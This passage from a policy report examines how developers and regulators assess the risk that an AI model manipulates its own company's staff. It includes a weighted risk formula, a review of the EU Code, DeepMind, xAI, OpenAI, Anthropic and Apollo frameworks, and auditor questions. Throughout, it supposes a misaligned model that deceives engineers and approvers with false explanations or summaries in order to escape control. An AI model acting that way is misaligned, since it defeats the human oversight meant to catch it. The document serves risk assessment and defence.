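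### What survives a tenfold error

Putting numbers on the five inputs is justified even when data are scarce, but it does not make them accurate. Critics may object that multiplying five guesses only makes them look scientific. Kaplan and Garrick answer a similar complaint by distinguishing frequency, which requires repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. In their view, a lack of data is the reason to use probabilities. Murray and colleagues publish detailed figures so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, but advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

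A better test is whether a conclusion would change if an input were wrong by a factor of ten. In the invented company, several conclusions hold:

- Code review causes a minority of the harm. If its consequence weight were ten times higher, it would cause 5 units out of 16.5, or 30%, while still supplying 98% of the successes.
- Sign-offs and approvals are the most harmful targets. The expected harm per attempt is 0.001 for code review, 0.3 for permission grants, 10 for sign-offs and 15 for approvals. Sign-offs are 33 times worse than permission grants on this measure, so one tenfold error would not reverse the order, but two in the same direction would.
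- An AI that targets sign-offs and approvals is more dangerous than one that spreads its attempts evenly. If the even attempt rate were 10% instead of 1%, the base case would rise to 120, which is still well below 550.

Other conclusions are less robust to error. Permission grants cause 6 units of harm and sign-offs 4, so a 1.5-fold error in either could make them equal. Approvals and sign-offs are just as close in harm per attempt. Permission grants would stay ahead of code review after one tenfold error, but only by 6 to 5. A claim that the total is below a limit of 20 would fail if the attempt rate were only twice the estimate.

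Some comparisons hardly depend on the inputs. Halving s reduces harm by the same amount as halving f, whatever their values, as long as changing one does not affect the other. If the AI's attempts are spread evenly, removing the 20 dangerous permissions reduces harm more than halving either factor whenever those permissions account for more than half of the harm from permission grants.

Some inputs also have less room for error than others. If the company estimates f at 0.5, the true value can be at most twice that, because f can't exceed 1. The company can count n. The consequence weight, C, has no upper limit. In Murray and colleagues' survey of nine cybersecurity experts, estimates of quantities such as damage varied far more than estimates of probabilities. The company should therefore expect its largest disagreements to be about C.

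Readers who distrust exact figures can use bands instead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries and sorts severity and likelihood into bands that span orders of magnitude. With tenfold bands for expected harm, permission grants, sign-offs and approvals would all fall between 1 and 10, and code review between 0.1 and 1. These bands would avoid a false distinction between 6 and 4, but they would imply a clear gap between approvals at 1.5 and code review at 0.5. A single threefold error could close that gap.

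The table may also omit a dangerous decision. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for everything the analysts have not thought of and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That fact is weak evidence when a developer has only a year or two of internal deployment. A company could estimate the extra row from how much each past revision of its inventory added to the total. If the last revision added 3 units of harm, a value of zero for the decisions still missing would be hard to defend.

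## What developers and regulators assess today

No public rule appears to require a developer to weight manipulation risk by the targeted employee's position. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, because its definition of harmful manipulation mentions powerful targets. Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people, but its framework treats manipulation mainly as something an outsider might do with a released model. Neither the code nor the framework distinguishes among a developer's own staff by the decisions they can make.

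### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

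Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods.

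Under this wording, a few people can matter as much as a large population. But the glossary doesn't define "high-stakes decision-maker", and the chapter has no scale for comparing one with another. A government minister would presumably qualify, though it is less clear whether an infrastructure engineer who can access the stored model weights would.

The word "enabling" also suggests a person who uses the model to manipulate others. In a manipulation attack, the model pursues its own goal. That fits better under loss of control, for which the Code lists misalignment and deception as possible causes. A company could therefore assess public persuasion under one heading and escape from human control under the other, without considering whether the model could mislead an employee.

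Other parts of the Code would suit a weighted estimate. Signatories must develop scenarios for each risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code also lists features that can make a risk systemic, including harm that is hard to reverse and disproportionate damage from a small number of events. A bad deployment approval could have both features. Before releasing a model, a signatory must report how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. That information could be a starting point for measuring exposure (n).

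However, the Code leaves the form of the estimate open. One of its examples combines a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but a single word such as "moderate" is also acceptable. The invented company in the previous section could report "moderate" whether its expected harm was 12 or 550.

The rules for accepting a risk focus more on the model. For the four specified risks, signatories must define tiers based on the model's capabilities and may add risk estimates. A tier based on capability alone works like the uniform success-rate threshold discussed at the start, because it doesn't account for which employees the model advises. Signatories must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that safeguards fail, but the margin doesn't identify which decisions need protection.

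Another weakness is that staff may start relying on a model before anyone has run the more rigorous evaluations. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but lighter tests can be enough at earlier stages. The Code still covers internal use, because signatories may continue to develop and use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

### Staff in the Code's security rules

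The Code's security appendix distinguishes between employees by their access. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or the systems that manage that access. They must also limit how many people have less protected access to the parameters, and check authorisations at least every six months.

These rules create two rough levels based on access, but none based on authority. A release approver without access to the parameters could fall outside the background checks, despite being able to put a dangerous model into use. Background checks also do little to prevent deception, as explained earlier.

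The Code defines insider threats as including hostile operations by humans, such as senior management, and by AI models. To protect against models, signatories must use sandboxes and check training data for tampering. They must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. If that training covers only disloyal colleagues, it will not prepare an engineer for a helpful AI assistant that gives a false explanation.

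The Code lists email filtering as its specific measure against social engineering. Filtering would catch some phishing, but an internal AI assistant can mislead an employee in a chat window or a code review. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but the Code doesn't require them to add one for AI assistants. The requirement for periodic "personnel integrity testing" may be more useful, since a developer could extend it to include the unannounced manipulation trials proposed earlier.

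### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework uses critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition Google adopted for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The definition covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in "identified high stakes contexts". In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the harmful manipulation level as exploratory.

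The Google experiments described earlier covered high-stakes contexts such as investing, but they counted participants equally, whatever authority they had at work.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework classes harmful manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a deployed or stolen model to cause harm. If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google must show that its deployment safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This requirement applies only to external deployment. For internal use, Google must still secure the model's weights, but the manipulation provisions don't require it to show that its own staff are protected.

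Under the framework, the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels is also considered acceptable, on the grounds that such a model should lack the capabilities for severe harm. This reasoning is a reasonable way to decide which models need closer study, but it is weaker when the harm depends on a particular employee's permissions. In the invented company, a 0.1% success rate still produced almost three times the base-case harm when the model concentrated on sign-offs and approvals.

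When judging misuse, Google can also consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards, since its own release might then add little risk. This criterion would be misleading if a developer applied it to manipulation of its own staff, because the added risk from an internal assistant comes partly from its position inside the company. A rival's public model, for example, cannot send recommendations to Google's internal approval queue.

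Manipulation of staff fits better in the framework's separate section on machine-learning research and misalignment. Residual risk assessments in that section cover high-risk internal deployments as well as external ones. They consider how effective the safeguards are, the model's propensities and how severe related events are. A Google assessor could use these rules to examine a case in which a model misled an employee, but would have to combine manipulation and misalignment, which the framework treats separately. When Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared, the approach to misalignment was still exploratory, while harmful manipulation was one of the four main risk domains.

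xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats loss of control as a behavioural risk and harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cybersecurity and weapons-related capabilities. A developer can have good reasons to test these separately, but someone then needs to combine the results for a model that might manipulate people to escape control.

### What Google's experiments leave out

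Akbulut and colleagues used the method behind the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card. They recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, and their results did not account for role, permissions or later checks. A developer can use this design to study how its model affects the public, but not to identify which employee's mistake would be most harmful.

The paper distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm occurs when a model tries to bypass someone's ability to reason, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that damages their own interests. This second definition is too narrow for staff decisions, because an engineer who wrongly grants access to the model weights may suffer no personal loss while the company and people outside it are harmed. A developer adapting the experiment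 would need to measure that wider harm separately, which is the purpose of the consequence weight (C).

The researchers used low-stakes outcomes because causing participants real harm would be unethical. A developer has the same constraint, but can simulate the permission and still record whether an authorised employee would have granted the real one.

Another limitation is that the researchers told the model not to deceive participants or invent misinformation in the condition where it had a covert goal but no order to manipulate. That condition is useful for studying influence without open instructions to manipulate, but it excludes the false technical explanations that a misaligned coding assistant might give. A low success rate there would therefore not show that staff can resist deception.

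### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, when it removed the category and said it would manage the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The restrictions and investigations mainly concern customers. The behavioural rules could also reduce manipulation of staff, but a misaligned model may not follow them. OpenAI could add manipulation of staff to the framework, either as its own category or as part of its work on misalignment.

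A weighted estimate would fit naturally in Anthropic's Risk Reports because the company's leaders already rely on them when signing off on safety evaluations. An assessor should check whether the latest report includes a pathway in which the model misleads an employee, and whether the analysis distinguishes employees by what they can approve or access. The assessor could not reconstruct the estimate from a general statement that the model is unlikely to sabotage the company.

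Anthropic's experiments provide only some of the missing inputs. In the 2024 sabotage test, participants made fictional business decisions, so their real permissions had no effect on the score. In the 2026 simulations, another AI played all the staff. Those simulations can show which colleague a model approaches and what it tries, but not how often a real person in that role would agree.

### AI systems as insiders

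In their memorandum for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues recommend bringing AI models into the insider-risk programmes of US government agencies and contractors. Many existing rules define an insider as a person or personnel, so the programmes may not cover a model that misuses its authorised access. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models adversarially in the environments where the models will work, monitor them continuously and strengthen controls as problems appear.

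The proposal addresses a growing number of deployments. The memorandum reports that the US military's GenAI.mil platform has reached over 1.3 million users and that AI models now operate on classified networks. It includes cleared personnel among the resources a model may have access to. This is a useful starting point for assessing manipulation risk, because a model may be able to reach a restricted system through someone it talks to.

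But the proposal focuses on what the model can access and does not grade the employees it might manipulate. Suppose one model helps staff format reports, and another with identical permissions advises the officials who grant access to classified systems. An inventory of permissions would rank the two models equally, even though misleading those officials could do far more harm.

The paper argues that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by humans, but acknowledges that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not mean a deployed model will behave the same way. For manipulation, the comparison with human insiders is also incomplete because a model can interact with many employees at once and provide the evidence they use. An agency that adopted the proposal could add a list of each model's regular users, the decisions it helps them make and the access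 those decisions can grant.

Dassanayake and colleagues' control argument combines monitoring conversations for manipulation, controlling how the model presents information, and strengthening the human and technical defences around it. Training employees to resist manipulation could reduce the success rate (s) in the risk formula, while an alert could reduce the check failure probability (f) if it arrived before the decision took effect. Developers can report this evidence in the safety case, but it does not weight the results by the employee's role.

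### What an outside auditor could request

Outside audits will not automatically fill the gap. Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, while the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Under either arrangement, what an auditor can usefully ask for depends on what the audit tests.

An auditor who tests only whether a developer followed its own safety framework can check every promise in it without seeing an estimate of manipulation risk weighted by employees' authority and access. If the developer promised to test manipulation on the public, the auditor would need evidence of that test, but not a list of employees who can release a model. The auditor would have more reason to ask for such a list if the developer had a broader duty to assess internal risks.

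An audit of internal controls could be useful even without an estimate. The auditor could request permission lists and approval histories, then check whether one person can authorise a dangerous action alone. This would help determine C and f. The auditor would also need a sample of the evidence behind the approvals, because an approval history would not show whether the approver relied on a false AI-written summary.

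The EU Code divides this work between different outside reviewers. Signatories must generally use independent evaluators to test models, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or no qualified evaluator is available. The Code's non-exhaustive list of information that evaluators should receive includes model specifications, relevant training data and past results, but not staff permissions. The Code separately provides for external security reviews, which might examine those permissions. One team could therefore measure the model's ability to manipulate while another examines who can access the stored weights, without anyone combining their findings.

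The AI Office can also request documentation of a signatory's evaluations and main risk decisions, which gives it grounds to ask how the company considered high-stakes decision-makers. But a company that used a qualitative rating might have no calculation to provide. The AI Office could question whether the rating was adequate, but the Code's flexible format would make it harder to insist on a formula that weights risk by the targeted employee's authority and access.

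Incident reports may eventually provide better data. A signatory to the Code must send an initial report describing the chain of events within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. The root cause analysis can come later, but must be in the final report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. If a misled engineer granted the access, the final report should identify that decision and the safeguards that failed. These reports cannot supply a success rate by themselves because they would omit most failed attempts. Signatories are asked to report patterns in near misses only where those may be connected to a serious incident.

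### Questions to put to a developer

An assessor can examine the developer's raw inputs before its total. Each question below covers something the frameworks or experiments leave out.

- Whom did you test, and what can those people approve? Google's participants came from crowd-working platforms. A developer that reports no successful manipulation in 5,000 trials should state how many involved people who approve releases. If only three did, those trials alone are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% for that role, at 95% confidence.

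- When did the estimate begin to cover internal use? Google's residual-risk test for manipulation applies to external deployment, and the EU Code's full assessment may come after staff have started using a model. The assessor should compare the date of the estimate with the date of first internal access, and ask what protected staff in between.

- Which employees count as high-stakes decision-makers? The Code uses the phrase without defining it. The developer should be able to trace several entries from a possible loss back to the people who could permit it, including an adviser with no formal authority. A list made up entirely of senior managers would probably be incomplete.

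- Whose losses does the consequence weight include? An experiment that measures harm to the person who was manipulated will miss harm to the company or the public. The assessor should ask for the reference event behind each weight, and whether the developer reduced any weight because it expected a later check to catch the mistake.

- How does the total change if the model chooses its targets? A capability threshold cannot answer this. The developer should rerun the estimate with the model making an attempt at every high-weight decision, then explain any reason for believing that it could not identify or reach those employees. Restrictions on the model's own access are not enough if an employee can act for it.

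- What did each reviewer read? The Code requires evidence that safeguards work, but does not specifically address two reviewers who rely on one AI-written summary. If a developer multiplies two 20% miss rates to get 4%, the assessor should ask about dependence. At the high level from the nuclear handbook, both reviewers would miss 12% of compromised decisions.

- What numbers lie behind a rating such as "moderate"? The developer should provide a range for each factor and show which changes would make the risk unacceptable. If it has no numbers, the assessor can still use the rating to discuss priorities, but should not accept it as proof that the risk is below a numerical limit.

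- Who can challenge the estimate? The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An assessor needs enough access to trace a sample of weights to live permissions and a sample of test results to raw records. The developer should also disclose any part that the assessed model wrote, summarised or scored.

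- Which changes would trigger a new estimate? The Code requires a framework assessment at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. Permissions can change much faster than that, so the developer should name the changes to models, permissions and review procedures that would make it recalculate, and identify who is responsible for noticing them.
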